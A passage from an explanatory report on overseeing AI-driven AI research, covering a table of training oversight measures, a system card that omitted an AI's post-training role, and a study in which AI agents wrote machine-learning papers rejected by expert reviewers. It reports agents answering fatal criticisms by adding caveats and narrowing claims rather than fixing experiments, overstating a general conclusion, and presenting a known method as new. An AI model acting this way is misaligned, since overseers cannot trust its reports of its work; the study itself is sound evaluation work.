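| Rewards | They come from several sources, and language models grade some training | How much of the reward depends on experts' judgements |
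| Training data | AI agents and people review it | What fraction people read, and whether they know the subject |
| Stopping a run | Unanswered alerts pause it, and each senior reviewer has a veto | How often a reviewer has used the veto |
| Outside assessment | Four groups have access, with a focus on alignment and safeguards | Whether anyone outside will check scientific labels |

System cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, can also leave out important facts about training. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, saving researchers several weeks, but the 81-page system card does not mention this. Readers therefore can't assume that a system card would mention a change in the role of human experts.

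### Two papers reviewed by the people who knew the answers

Kirgis and colleagues also carried out one of the most careful recent reviews of scientific work by AI agents. They took research questions from two machine-learning papers that were not yet public and gave each question to an agent. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. They had spent months on the same question, and the agent could not find their results online.

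The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, additional computing for experiments and full access to the web. They ran hundreds of experiments and did all the engineering except for fixing one software fault, which the researchers had to do. The authors were impressed by the literature searches and found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own, but they rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

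The lower score went to a paper about a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design a way to detect when new data made the model less accurate, using a feature specific to how such models work. It tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "proof by example". He objected only to the general conclusion, since his own experience confirmed that the signals the agent tried do not work.

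Nguyen also recognized that the alarm the agent proposed instead closely matched published methods, and noticed that the main text and the appendix described it differently. A reader without his knowledge of the field might have noticed the inconsistency but would probably have thought the method was new. The alarm's performance fell from 0.76 on artificial changes in the data to 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

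The other paper was about controlling a language model's personality by adjusting its parameters. To make a model more formal, for example, the agent trained it on formal text, then measured formality largely by counting words from a list of typically formal ones. The reviewer, David Africa, pointed out that this is potentially circular, because the training teaches the model those words. He also found that the agent had hand-picked its five traits and omitted a control, a model trained on ordinary instructions. Omitting this control is the same kind of fault as omitting the fluorescence check from the enzyme plan.

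AI reviewers had raised many of these objections while the agents were still working. Across about fifteen rounds, the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance. But it listed the fatal problems among many small ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. An outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave those recommendations too much weight.

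Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviews could supply a reward for training, since the AI reviewers reliably rejected the two bad papers they were given. The researchers add that a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well. Testing whether AI reviewers can recognize good research would require giving them good papers too.

Two rejections are weak evidence of how often such agents fail, since an agent that produced an acceptable paper half the time would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same weaknesses. This makes it less likely that the weaknesses were due to one model or its software, but the repeat did not test a new research question. They plan further tests with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

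The reviews were also not blind. Both reviewers knew that an AI had written the paper, had answered the question in their own way, and co-authored the study. In a side comment that he said he would leave out of a real review, Africa complained that the agent's paper missed the point of his own. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they disclose this as a possible bias. The team published the reviews, so other specialists can check the criticisms. The most serious ones, such as the objection that the paper infers a general impossibility from a few failed signals, do not depend on a preference for one approach.

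No human team attempted the same questions in six days, so the study does not compare agents with people under equal conditions. Kirgis and colleagues say they studied only two papers because careful grading takes experts days.
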